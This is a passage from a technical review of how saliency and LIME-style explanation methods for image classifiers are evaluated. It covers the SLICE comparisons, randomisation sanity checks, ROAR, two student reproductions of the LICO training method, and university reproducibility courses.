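| Deletion score | 0.005 to 0.01 | 11 |

The consistency gain is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The AOPC gains are tiny, although their p-values are around one in a million or smaller. Those p-values show that SLICE does better on most images, but not by how much. Bora and colleagues attribute the low AOPC values to their use of SLICE's own mild blur to remove superpixels, which barely changes the predicted probability. That choice also gives SLICE an advantage, because its formula predicts how the network responds to blur, while LIME's predicts how it responds to black patches. CartoonX had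 the same advantage in its distortion test.

Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the comparison on Pets, PASCAL VOC and a third dataset, MS COCO. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME. They disputed the claim that it has higher fidelity, because LIME often had higher Ground Truth Overlap, which measures how well the highlighted superpixels match the object's outline. They also introduced an alternative AOPC test meant to treat the methods equally.

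LIME's better overlap with an outline doesn't contradict the published AOPC results, because overlap doesn't measure fidelity to the network. But it does count against another argument in the SLICE supplement, where Bora and colleagues point out that in their example SLICE's positive superpixels lie strictly within the cat while LIME's are scattered. To settle the fidelity question, a re-implementer could score both methods with black patches and with blur. If each method scores better under the kind of removal it uses itself, neither is more faithful in general.

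Even the consistency result needs care, because a program that ignores the network and always ranks superpixels from left to right gets a perfect CCM. Part of SLICE's gain is automatic, since it drops superpixels with unstable signs before the metric counts unstable signs. The larger part comes from the blur. With blur alone, the median CCM was at most 0.22 below that of full SLICE, and with feature elimination alone it was more than 0.5 below. SLICE also takes about four times as long per image as LIME. An average of four LIME runs would be a fairer baseline than a single run, because it would take roughly the same time as SLICE and halve the random error in the coefficients.

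Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose GRID-LIME, an alternative that replaces superpixels with a regular grid, needs less computation and improves stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that the way LIME divides up a scanned page affected its consistency more than anything else tested. Superpixels break text into many irregular pieces, so LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same samples. A grid with fewer cells would be even more stable, but it would show less about which parts of the page the network uses.

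### The randomisation test and its re-examinations

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and after each step compared the new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

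Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that methods can fail this test despite doing well on other metrics.

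For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the outcome depended on how the map was processed. Suppose four pixels have importance 0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 before randomisation and 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 afterwards. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.2. If the program takes absolute values first, as many visualisations do, the maps are identical and the correlation is 1. Adebayo and colleagues saw this pattern on ImageNet. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. For handwritten digits, multiplying by the input makes the maps even more alike, because the black background has the value 0 and so gets zero importance from any network.

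*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests on both images and text. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation again dropped to nearly zero after the first layer was randomised. But according to the paper, results also vary with how the random weights are drawn, so a re-implementer needs to record that setting too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes the more basic objection that most photographs show one object, so even a random network's map may outline that object because nothing else in the picture has strong edges. The paper therefore uses images that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label, and should differ from the map of a random network.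 Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass, and the paper concludes that the sanity checks give no reason to prefer one over the other. That goes a little far, since on ordinary photographs guided backpropagation still produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, and someone debugging a network on such photographs needs maps that differ between the two.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a different criticism, of how the test is scored. The test counts low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as success, so adding random noise to a map improves its score. Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and some statistics of the network's activity hardly change. A clean, accurate map should therefore still partly resemble the original, but it scores worse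 than a noisy map that doesn't.

The test is therefore better for ruling out methods than for ranking them. A map that stays the same when every weight is randomised can't depend on the weights. But a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.3 when half the layers have been randomised may only mean more noise. Researchers still use the test, and the choice of similarity measure affects the result. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), saliency maps from before and after randomisation were more similar when measured with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

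The randomisation test also complements CCM, because each detects a failure that the other misses. An explainer that ranks superpixels from left to right gets a perfect CCM but fails the randomisation test completely, while one that outputs pure noise passes the test but gets a poor CCM.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A network trained on whole photographs may behave unpredictably when part of a photograph is greyed out. If its predicted probability falls, either the removed pixels contained information it relied on or the unfamiliar grey patch disrupted the prediction, and the deletion score can't distinguish the two. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, avoids this problem by training a new network on images with such patches. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones can't replace.

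ROAR also has an advantage for evaluating training-time methods. A re-implementer can take the maps from the baseline and the new method, delete the pixels marked by each set of maps from a separate copy of the dataset, and train identical networks on the two copies. Differences in confidence between the original networks then affect the result only through their maps.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but a more serious objection to ROAR is that the network that produces the score isn't the network that the map explains. In the red-dot experiment, a correct map for the marked class highlights the dot. ROAR would remove the dot from those images and train again, and the new network could learn to recognise the object instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would score badly. ROAR measures which pixels carry irreplaceable information about the label, but a network can ignore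 those pixels and use others.

The shape of the holes can also reveal an image's class. If an explainer's map outlines every fish perfectly and those pixels are removed, the new network can still recognise the fish by the shape of the hole, so the removed pixels will seem unimportant. Filling the holes with colours from the surrounding pixels makes their shape harder to detect. Shuffling the holes between images of different classes tests for the problem, because any accuracy that depends on their shape should then disappear.

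### What to report while no metric is settled

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) points out that no metric is generally accepted. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found no standard evaluation procedure, and found code for only about half of the variants. Researchers who do compare their variant with an earlier one often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because those two have code, so the usual baselines may not be the strongest.

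Some of the newest work examines why a score is high before accepting it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with the best linear formula that must match the model's output exactly at the case it explains, a condition LIME doesn't have to meet. LIME's apparent advantage in fidelity grew with its mismatch at that point and vanished as the mismatch closed. On 56 of 160 tasks, LIME did worse despite its greater freedom. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) want to use explanations to choose between models of similar accuracy, and propose a method called AXE that evaluates explanations without a known correct answer. A metric used for that choice has to separate the quality of the explanation from the properties of the model, which deletion failed to do with the red dot.

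A re-implementer can't wait for doubts about the metric to be settled, but can report the original metric alongside other results. Without the original metric, nobody can tell whether the published number reproduces. The report can give the metric's fill, blur strength, patch size, normalisation, direction and class (predicted or labelled), along with the score of a random pixel order on every network.

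Another option is a metric that the method doesn't optimise, chosen to fit the claim. For SLICE, that could be deletion with the dataset's average colour, which neither SLICE nor LIME uses. For a claim that a training method makes maps fit human expectations, it could be the share of the map's weight that falls inside the object's outline. Stability scores under cropping or shifting are riskier on their own because, as Bartak and colleagues point out, a map that marks every pixel equally gets the best possible score.

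The last is a control with a known answer, and the red dot, used differently, works well for this. The re-implementer should first erase the dot from some marked images and check that the prediction collapses. If it doesn't, the network may be using the object instead. If it does, the correct map is known, and an explainer that doesn't put the dot among its top-ranked pixels has failed, whatever its insertion score. If the published score reproduces but the explainer fails this control, the report should list the score as reproduced and the claim of better explanations as unsupported.

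## Two student re-implementations of one paper: LICO

Two student teams ran into most of these problems when they re-implemented LICO, a training method claimed to improve both saliency maps and accuracy. Neither team found these improvements.

In *LICO* (NeurIPS 2023), Lei, Li and colleagues suspect that saliency maps miss parts of objects because the labels that image classifiers learn from carry so little information. If a photograph is labelled "goldfish", for example, "carp" and "teapot" count as equally wrong answers. Lei and colleagues get more information from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on a huge number of images with captions. CLIP's text network turns phrases into lists of numbers, and the list for "goldfish" should be closer to the one for "carp" than to the one for "teapot".

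### The two added losses

During LICO training, the program passes each image through the classifier's convolutional layers, which produce N feature maps. It also passes a prompt through CLIP's text network, whose weights stay fixed. The prompt consists of 12 learned "context tokens", lists of numbers that stand in for words, followed by the class name. A small extra network converts CLIP's output for each token to the size of a feature map, which is 49 numbers for the 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-50. The program can then compare feature maps F with tokens G. The training objective is

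L = L(CE) + α · L(MM) + β · L(OT), with α = 10 and β = 1

L(CE) is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. L(MM), the manifold-matching loss, compares images within a batch of B. For image i, the program measures the distance D from its features to those of every image in the batch and turns the distances into shares that add up to 1:

qᵢⱼ = exp(−D(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)/τ) / Σₛ exp(−D(Fᵢ, Fₛ)/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the shares favour near neighbours. The same formula applied to the prompts gives shares pᵢⱼ, and the loss measures how far the two sets of shares differ:

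L(MM) = (1/B) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Suppose a batch holds a goldfish, a carp and a teapot. The goldfish prompt is at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the goldfish, carp and teapot prompts, and the goldfish image is at distances 0, 2 and 2 from the corresponding images. With τ = 1, the prompt shares are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the image shares are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, and the goldfish contributes 0.115 to the sum. To reduce this contribution, the network has to move the carp's features closer to the goldfish's and the teapot's further away.

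L(OT), the optimal-transport loss, works within a single image. It matches feature maps with tokens as cheaply as possible:

L(OT) = min over T of Σₙ Σₘ Tₙₘ · c(fₙ, gₘ)

Here c is the cost of matching map n with token m, and T records how much of each map goes to each token. All maps have equal weight, as do all tokens. Suppose map 1 has a cost of 0.1 with token 1 and 0.9 with token 2, and map 2 has a cost of 0.8 with token 1 and 0.2 with token 2. The lowest-cost plan matches map 1 with token 1 and map 2 with token 2, for a total of (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Training then makes each map resemble its token, and Lei and colleagues hope that different tokens will stand for different parts of the object. After training, the program discards everything to do with text, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

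### The published gains

These are the ImageNet scores, multiplied by 100, that Lei and colleagues report without and with LICO. The last column is the change in insertion minus deletion.

| Explanation method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 → 57.1 | 13.3 → 15.1 | +1.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.0 → 51.2 | 14.8 → 11.7 | +4.3 |
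| RISE | 54.0 → 54.9 | 11.7 → 10.8 | +1.8 |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 → 55.6 | 11.5 → 11.2 | +0.8 |
| Group-CAM | 56.8 → 55.2 | 12.3 → 10.5 | +0.2 |

The published table swaps the overall baseline scores of RISE and Score-CAM, which makes RISE's gain look like 0.5 and Score-CAM's like 2.1. The largest insertion gain, 3.6 points for Grad-CAM, comes with a worse deletion score. None of these scores has a ±. Lei and colleagues describe the baseline as a pre-trained ImageNet model. If they downloaded it, LICO may not be the only difference between the two networks' training.

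On ImageNet, accuracy rises only from 76.13% to 76.27% for ResNet-50, a difference of 70 of the 50,000 validation images, and from 69.76% to 69.83% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it rises from 80.9 ± 0.18 to 82.2 ± 0.02. Lei and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the larger number of classes. They don't define the ± or give the number of runs.

They also write that LICO consistently improves both of their CIFAR networks when training data are scarce, but their own table contradicts this. With 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, LICO raises the accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 32.3% to 35.5% but lowers that of PreAct-ResNet-18 from 23.7% to 21.4%.

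The ablations matter a great deal to a re-implementer because they show that LICO's gains depend on how the program handles the prompt. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the overall score is 40.2 without LICO. LICO raises it to 42.0 with 12 context tokens, but scores only 37.7 with four context tokens and 36.3 with none, both below the baseline. The program also shuffles the context tokens at every training step. Without shuffling, LICO reaches 81.3% on CIFAR-100, so shuffling accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3 points gained. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, LICO without shuffling reaches 95.45%, slightly below the baseline's 95.6%.

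### Two reports from Amsterdam

Both student teams worked at the University of Amsterdam and published their reports in 2024 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Fletcher and colleagues also presented theirs as a poster at NeurIPS that December. The online catalogue ML Anthology lists the report by Bartak and colleagues under another team member, Szewczyk, so a reader could mistake it for a third study.

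Imagenette in the table is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Arrows run from the baseline to LICO.

| | Fletcher and colleagues | Bartak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Own training loop, matching loss and metrics; tried the released transport loss and their own | Released transport loss; own code for most of the rest; maps and metrics from another project |
| Network | Wide ResNet; for ImageNet, ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
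| Data | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette, 20% of ImageNet, PartImageNet | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-S50 |
| Epochs | 200 on CIFAR, 90 on Imagenette and ImageNet | 100 |
| Seeds | Three; one on ImageNet | Three for the main ImageNet-S50 models, one for the others |
| Temperature | Learned without a limit; fixed at 1 in one test | Learned, between 0.01 and 1 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.1 → 77.3 | 74.3 → 73.1 |
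| Accuracy on larger images | Imagenette 87.3 → 86.8; ImageNet 49.8 → 48.2 | ImageNet-S50 82.2 → 81.6 |
| Grad-CAM insertion | Imagenette 77.1 → 74.5; ImageNet 32.6 → 24.7 | ImageNet-S50 72.7 → 70.6 |
| Grad-CAM deletion | Imagenette 23.0 → 25.5; ImageNet 5.3 → 4.4 | ImageNet-S50 24.3 → 26.3 |

On the 20% subset of ImageNet, the insertion and deletion scores both fell. Both would also fall for a less confident network with the same saliency maps, so the improved deletion score isn't evidence of better maps.

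### Gaps in the paper and the released code

Lei and colleagues say in their abstract that the source code is available. According to Bartak and colleagues, the repository had no public code until 12 January 2024, and even then it lacked a complete training loop and all the experiments. Fletcher and colleagues list the matching loss as missing, while Bartak and colleagues found part of it, so the two teams may have looked at different versions of the code.

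The paper also leaves out the depth and width of the Wide ResNet and refers to earlier work for these settings. Fletcher and colleagues followed that work and chose 28 layers, with a width factor of 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. Bartak and colleagues point out that the paper never defines the cost c in the transport loss and gives no details on how to normalise the features. Their first runs were unstable, so they scaled all feature vectors to length 1.

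A more serious problem is that the released code sometimes differs from the paper. Fletcher and colleagues found that the code reduces the text network's output to one vector per class, whereas the paper describes one vector per token. In the example above, if only token 1 existed, both maps would have to go to it, at a transport cost of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. Training could lower that cost only by making every feature map resemble the same vector, instead of assigning different maps to different words. Fletcher and colleagues think this makes the transport loss meaningless.

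The published ablation closest to the released code is the one with no context tokens, although the code's single vector also carries some information from the learned context. That version of LICO scored 75.64% on ImageNet, below the baseline's 76.13%. If the released code produced the main results, the paper describes the wrong method. If it didn't, anyone who relies on the code is probably testing a version that doesn't work.

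Bartak and colleagues found a different mismatch in the matching loss, where the code exponentiates D instead of −D. They followed the paper and used −D. With D, the prompt shares in the goldfish example become 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, so the loss depends mostly on the teapot and very little on the carp. Two identical sets of distances would still give a loss of zero, but training would concentrate on the most distant pairs. Neither team reports comparing the two signs.

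They also noticed a weakness in the design. CLIP's text network processes text from left to right, so its output for a context token can't depend on a class name that comes later. When the class name is at the end, each of the 12 context tokens has the same output for every class. The paper's formula uses one set of context tokens for all classes, but Fletcher and colleagues found that the released code learns a separate set for each class, which would avoid this problem.

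The shuffling might also matter here. In the text of their paper, Lei and colleagues shuffle only the context tokens, but in their algorithm listing they also shuffle the class name. If the class name moves forward, the tokens behind it can carry information about the class. Neither student report mentions shuffling. If a team left it out, the published result to compare against was a gain of 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, rather than 1.3, and a small loss on CIFAR-10.

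A short reply from Lei and colleagues could have filled most of these gaps. Fletcher and colleagues wrote to them for more than four weeks. Some code appeared in the repository after they asked about it, but their questions were never answered. Bartak and colleagues tried both email and GitHub and got no reply during their project. A short arXiv search found no published reply to either report and no third test of LICO, though it could have missed one.

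### A temperature without a limit

Lei and colleagues let the network learn the temperature τ during training and mention no limit on it. Both teams noticed that the matching loss can therefore fall towards 0 without the network learning any matching. As τ grows, every D/τ approaches 0 and every exponential approaches 1, so each image share and prompt share approaches 1/B. The logarithm of their ratio then approaches 0, and so does the loss.

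In the goldfish example, the contribution of 0.115 at τ = 1 falls to 0.0031 at τ = 10 and 0.00003 at τ = 100, although no image has moved. For large τ, the contribution of image i is approximately

Varⱼ(D(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) − D(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)) / (2τ²)

where the variance runs over the images in the batch. The differences in the example are 0, 1 and −1, with a variance of 2/3, so the formula gives 0.33/τ². Multiplying the temperature by ten divides the loss by a hundred, and the training signal that reaches the image features shrinks at the same rate. No other part of the objective depends on τ, so nothing there stops it from rising.

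This shows only that the loss can vanish. The incentive to raise τ weakens in proportion to 1/τ³ as τ grows, so τ may not grow much in 200 epochs. Neither student report gives the value that τ reached, which would have been easy to log.

Lei and colleagues plot the divergence between prompts and image features on CIFAR-10 and interpret its steady fall as evidence that the features approach the prompts. A rising temperature τ would produce the same curve even if the features did not move. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recomputing the curve with τ held constant.

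Fletcher and colleagues tested a fixed temperature of 1 on CIFAR-10:

| | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM, overall | Grad-CAM++, overall | RISE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6 ± 0.09 | 25.8 | 11.8 | 35.7 |
| LICO, learned τ | 93.5 ± 0.08 | 30.1 | 2.2 | 34.0 |
| LICO, τ = 1 | 93.4 ± 0.08 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Fixing the temperature didn't help. The team that tried this concludes that the choice is unlikely to matter and writes that it had no significant effect "across datasets", but they tested only one dataset. Bartak and colleagues learned the temperature but kept τ between 0.01 and 1, by multiplying the distances by the exponential of a learned number between 0 and log 100. LICO didn't beat the baseline in their experiments either. The published description does allow a runaway temperature, which is a real flaw, but this probably doesn't explain the failures.

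### Which gains the runs exclude

The confidence intervals below are wide because each method was run with only three seeds. They are Welch's t intervals, which allow the two methods to have different spreads. They also depend on whether the reported ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. Bartak and colleagues say they report standard deviations. Fletcher and colleagues don't specify, so the last column shows how much wider their intervals would be if they reported standard errors.

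| Result, LICO minus baseline | Published change | New change | 95% interval, ± as standard deviation | 95% interval, ± as standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher and colleagues: CIFAR-100 accuracy | +1.3 | −0.8 | −2.7 to +1.1 | −4.0 to +2.4 |
| Fletcher and colleagues: CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | +3.2 | −9.9 | −13.7 to −6.1 | −16.5 to −3.3 |
| Fletcher and colleagues: CIFAR-10 accuracy | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 | −1.4 to +0.8 |
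| Bartak and colleagues: ImageNet-S50 accuracy | +0.07 (full ImageNet) | −0.6 | −3.7 to +2.5 | – |
| Bartak and colleagues: Grad-CAM insertion | +3.6 (full ImageNet) | −2.1 | −4.9 to +0.7 | – |
| Bartak and colleagues: Grad-CAM deletion | +1.8 (full ImageNet) | +2.0 | +0.3 to +3.7 | – |

The runs with 2,500 images rule out any gain, including the published one, under either reading. This is the clearest result in the two reports, but also the most likely to reflect a difference in training. Fletcher and colleagues' baseline got 28.5% there, compared with 32.3% in the paper, and they suspect that Lei and colleagues did something they didn't describe. The difference may be the length of training. At a batch size of 64, 200 passes through 2,500 images take about 8,000 updates, against almost 150,000 for the full training set. If Lei and colleagues used the same number of updates in both cases,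 they trained their networks on the 2,500 images for far longer than Fletcher and colleagues did.

The published gain of 1.3 points on the full CIFAR-100 is only just outside the interval, and only if the ± is a standard deviation. The runs can't rule out the published accuracy gains on CIFAR-10, or gains as small as those on ImageNet. Detecting a gain of 0.07 or 0.14 points would take far more seeds than a student team can run. Fletcher and colleagues write that LICO lowered accuracy "across the board". Average accuracy fell on every dataset, but on the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette the intervals include zero.

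Bartak and colleagues' results rule out an insertion gain of 3.6 points on ImageNet-S50. Both they and Lei and colleagues found that LICO worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score, by 1.8 points in Lei and colleagues' paper, so the two sets of Grad-CAM results disagree only on insertion.

### Errors in the reports

The CIFAR-100 interval depends on which table is used, because Fletcher and colleagues report two different sets of results for the same comparison. Their main accuracy table gives 78.1 ± 0.66 for the baseline and 77.3 ± 0.90 for LICO, while their ablation table gives 77.7 ± 0.08 and 77.0 ± 1.08. With the ablation figures, the interval runs from −3.4 to +2.0 and no longer excludes the published gain.

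Whether LICO's matching loss appears to help by itself also depends on which table's baseline is used. With the matching loss alone, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 78.6 ± 0.33. That is 0.9 points above the baseline in the ablation table, with an interval of +0.1 to +1.7 if the ± is a standard deviation. It is 0.5 points above the baseline in the main table, with an interval of −0.9 to +1.9. The matching loss may help by itself, but a reader can't tell without the per-seed results.

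The ImageNet comparison is also unclear. Fletcher and colleagues write in the text that they used ResNet-18, but a table caption lists the ImageNet baseline as ResNet-50. If only the baseline was a ResNet-50, LICO was tested on a smaller network than the baseline. The same caption lists the Wide ResNets with 18 layers, while the text gives 28.

Some of their explanation scores are probably too noisy to interpret. The CIFAR-10 baseline appears in both the main results and the temperature test, with an overall RISE score of 41.5 in one and 35.7 in the other. LICO and the baseline differ by less than 2 points on RISE in each experiment, so if the settings were the same both times, retraining changes the score more than LICO does. The Grad-CAM scores for CIFAR-100 also contain an arithmetic error, since 44.0 − 19.2 is 24.8 but the table has 26.2. Correcting it reduces LICO's deficit from 2.6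 points to 1.2.

Bartak and colleagues used three seeds only for their most important ImageNet-S50 models. Their CIFAR-100 comparison, 74.3% against 73.1%, used one run per method. If accuracy varied as much between seeds as it did in Fletcher and colleagues' main table, a gap of 1.2 points between two runs would not be unusual.

They also used a single seed to test two changes to the prompt. Giving each class its own context tokens raised accuracy from 81.6% to 81.9% and the share of the saliency map that falls on the object from 39.6% to 41.8%. Putting the class name first raised that share to 41.9% but lowered accuracy to 80.5%. Bartak and colleagues say the second change significantly improved interpretability. But all these results lie inside the 95% prediction interval for one more run of ordinary LICO, which is 80.3% to 82.9% for accuracy and about 33% to 47% for the share on the object.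 Both changes are reasonable but still need testing. Testing the first matters because the released code uses separate context tokens for each class.

Two smaller problems affect how to interpret their accuracy results. They evaluated on only 752 images, so the 0.6-point gap between LICO and the baseline on ImageNet-S50 amounts to about four images. They also write that Lei and colleagues ran their experiments once. That may be true for ImageNet, but the LICO paper reports its CIFAR results with a ±, which implies several runs.

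### From two failures to a verdict on LICO

The weakest step in concluding from these failures that the claimed gains do not hold is the assumption that the teams rebuilt LICO correctly. Fletcher and colleagues' CIFAR-100 baseline, which contains no part of LICO, is 2.8 points below the published one. They set aside 5% of the training images for validation, but that explains at most some of the gap, so something else in the general training setup differed.

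Fletcher and colleagues tried to rule out a single bad guess as the cause of the failure. They tried the released transport loss and then wrote their own from the paper's description, but neither reproduced the gains. They also trained 25 combinations of the weights α and β on CIFAR-100 with one seed. The best combination left out the transport loss and scored 78.7%, against 77.9% with both weights at zero. Accuracy tended to fall as the weight on that loss increased. They suspect that their transport loss differs from the original, so they rightly conclude that LICO is not reproducible from the paper and the public code.

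A second failure would be stronger evidence if the teams had worked independently. They came from the same university, started from the same incomplete repository and both used its transport loss, at least at first. A bug in the transport loss code, or a step missing from the paper, could have affected both results. However, each team wrote its own matching loss, and they handled the temperature differently.

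Chance could easily explain the accuracy differences on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and ImageNet-S50, but it can't plausibly explain the loss of 9.9 points with 2,500 images.

Fletcher and colleagues used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, as Lei and colleagues did, so the published claim covers their experiment if they guessed the width correctly. Bartak and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for half as many epochs, which tests only the general claim that LICO improves classifiers. All the insertion and deletion scores in the LICO paper come from the full ImageNet, and neither team ran that experiment. Fletcher and colleagues came closest, with one run on a fifth of the data.

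Bartak and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50 using an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. An epoch took 223 seconds with LICO and 87 without. If time grows in proportion to the number of images, 90 epochs on the full ImageNet would take about 111 hours with LICO and 43 without. One pair of runs, with and without LICO, would therefore take about 154 GPU-hours, and three pairs about 460.

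Even if an ImageNet run succeeded, the metric would remain in doubt, because insertion and deletion scores also depend on the network, as the red-dot experiment suggested. In an appendix, Lei and colleagues describe a related problem that they call paradoxical. For some photographs with several objects, LICO's maps cover more of the objects but get worse insertion and deletion scores.

Both teams therefore also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. Fletcher and colleagues used PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines, and divided the area where map and object overlap by their combined area. This ratio fell from 0.185 ± 0.005 to 0.141 ± 0.008 with LICO. Bartak and colleagues found that the share of the map's weight on the object fell from 45.9% to 39.6%, with an interval of −9.7 to −2.9 points for the change. If the teams trained LICO properly, these results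 are evidence against the claim that its maps match what people expect.

Lei and colleagues report the opposite on a third measure, the pointing game, which counts how often the map's peak falls inside a box around the object. For Grad-CAM, LICO raised that rate from 56.7% to 56.9%. All three results could be correct, because a map's peak can stay on the object while more of its weight spreads into the background.

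## Reproduction as coursework: design, results and limits

The two LICO reports, like those on XRec and generative causal explanations, came from the University of Amsterdam, where students in a master's course reproduce published papers for their grade. Such courses have produced many reports, which together may look like a measure of how reliable the field is.

### The Amsterdam course

*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2022) describes a graduate course on those four subjects in AI, known as FACT-AI. Its main component is a project in which each group tries to reproduce the results of an algorithm from a leading AI conference and writes a report. In the first year, the staff put the groups' code in a public repository. In the second, they encouraged the groups to submit their reports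 to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual call for such work, and the journal *ReScience* accepted nine of them.

An article by the University of Amsterdam covers the third year, January 2022. The course is compulsory for master's students in artificial intelligence and runs full-time for four weeks. The reproduction determines the grade. Each group has its own experienced supervisor, who answers questions and follows the writing critically. Paul Hilders, whose group of four won the challenge's best paper award that year, recalls that students start with no research experience. Amsterdam students wrote 21 of the 43 reports the challenge accepted.

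This shows that beginners with good supervision can write publishable reports after a month's work. The article gives neither the number of reports submitted nor their verdicts, so readers can't tell from it how often published results hold up.

Four weeks also limit the available computing time. One GPU running day and night provides 672 hours, and reading, programming and writing might leave a third of that for the final runs. At nearly 10 hours per run, as for XRec, a group could train about 22 models, enough for two methods with ten seeds each or ten variants with two seeds each.

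### The challenge and its journal

Joelle Pineau launched the challenge in 2018 as a small community experiment, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. What the organisers ask for has changed several times since then:

| Edition | Route to publication | What the organisers encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Early editions | *ReScience*, an open journal for computational reproductions | Pick a paper, try to reproduce it and report what happened |
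| 2023 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Results beyond the original paper, preferably on several papers |
| 2025 | TMLR, then a one-day conference at Princeton | "Novel, unpublished research" on reproducibility |
| 2026 | TMLR, then an official track at the NeurIPS conference | Confirmations, partial replications and failures, as well as extensions |

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *Announcing MLRC 2023* explains the move from *ReScience* to TMLR. *ReScience* was not popular in machine learning, and Google Scholar did not index it properly. Reviews were often uninformative, which the organisers attributed partly to reviewers having to read the original paper as well as the report. More than 90% of papers now came with code, and many participants had simply run that code and compared the numbers, so the organisers discouraged "simple reproduction work".

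Teams now submit their reports to TMLR, which reviews them in public and can give them a "reproducibility certification". The challenge's committee then checks only whether each report fits the programme. For the 2025 conference, held on 21 August, Sinha (2024), in *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* asked teams to announce their submissions by 21 February and to have TMLR's decision by 20 June. A group that finished a course at the end of January had about three weeks to turn its report into a journal submission. Explainable-AI work has been accepted. In June 2025, for example, TMLR (2025) certified a four-author study of Discover-then-Name concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers designed to base their output on nameable concepts.

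For 2026, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires papers to have been accepted by TMLR between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. Teams will present their work in Sydney in December, but the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings rather than the conference's. NeurIPS set 7 October for notifying authors. The call invites "rigorous confirmation of prior results", which the 2025 call did not list among its topics. This is an improvement for students, whose most useful result may be confirming a published gain.

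### A bachelor's practical in Siegen

The University of Siegen ran a different kind of course in 2025, in which bachelor's students worked alone or in teams of two or three for a whole semester. They chose their own papers and published their full results online as technical reports, without needing a journal to accept them first. Joeran Beel, who runs the practical, summarises six projects by eleven students. Most of the projects deal with recommender systems, and none concerns explainable AI.

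Five of the six reports broadly confirmed the original work. The exception was a critical study of The AI Scientist, a commercial system for automating research. Two of the five confirmations concern the same paper, which Beel had co-written. The students may well be right, but they were checking their teacher's result in his own course, so their agreement deserves less weight. However, they also had unusually easy access to someone who knew the missing details.

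Beel argues that such projects teach critical reading, debugging and a healthy scepticism. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence for this from Delft University of Technology, where the team set up an online repository for reproductions. The 144 anonymous responses they collected from students and AI researchers suggest that students who do a reproduction project value reproductions more and become more critical thinkers. However, the students assessed themselves, and a course can teach scepticism well even if many of its reports reach the wrong verdict.

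### Selection and the incentive to find something new

The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge found that participants tend to choose papers whose experiments run on one ordinary GPU, so their reports provide little evidence about methods that need a computing cluster. Papers with good code and clear instructions may also be overrepresented, since a supervisor who has to guide a group of students to a result in four weeks has good reason to prefer them.

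Publication adds a second round of selection. Suppose a course produces 40 reports, and half of them confirm the original claim. If a journal accepts 6 of the confirmations and 12 of the failures, two thirds of the published reports are failures, compared with half of all reports. The bias could also favor confirmations, if groups that fail suspect their own code and don't submit. Readers can't tell which effect is larger without the unpublished reports.

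From 2023 to 2025, the challenge also encouraged extensions. A group with 22 training runs can use them to measure one published gain precisely, or to try the method on new data and add an improvement of its own. The second choice makes a more interesting report, but it leaves fewer seeds for testing the original claim and makes lucky results more likely. The improvements to LICO's prompt were measured with a single seed and may have been due to chance.

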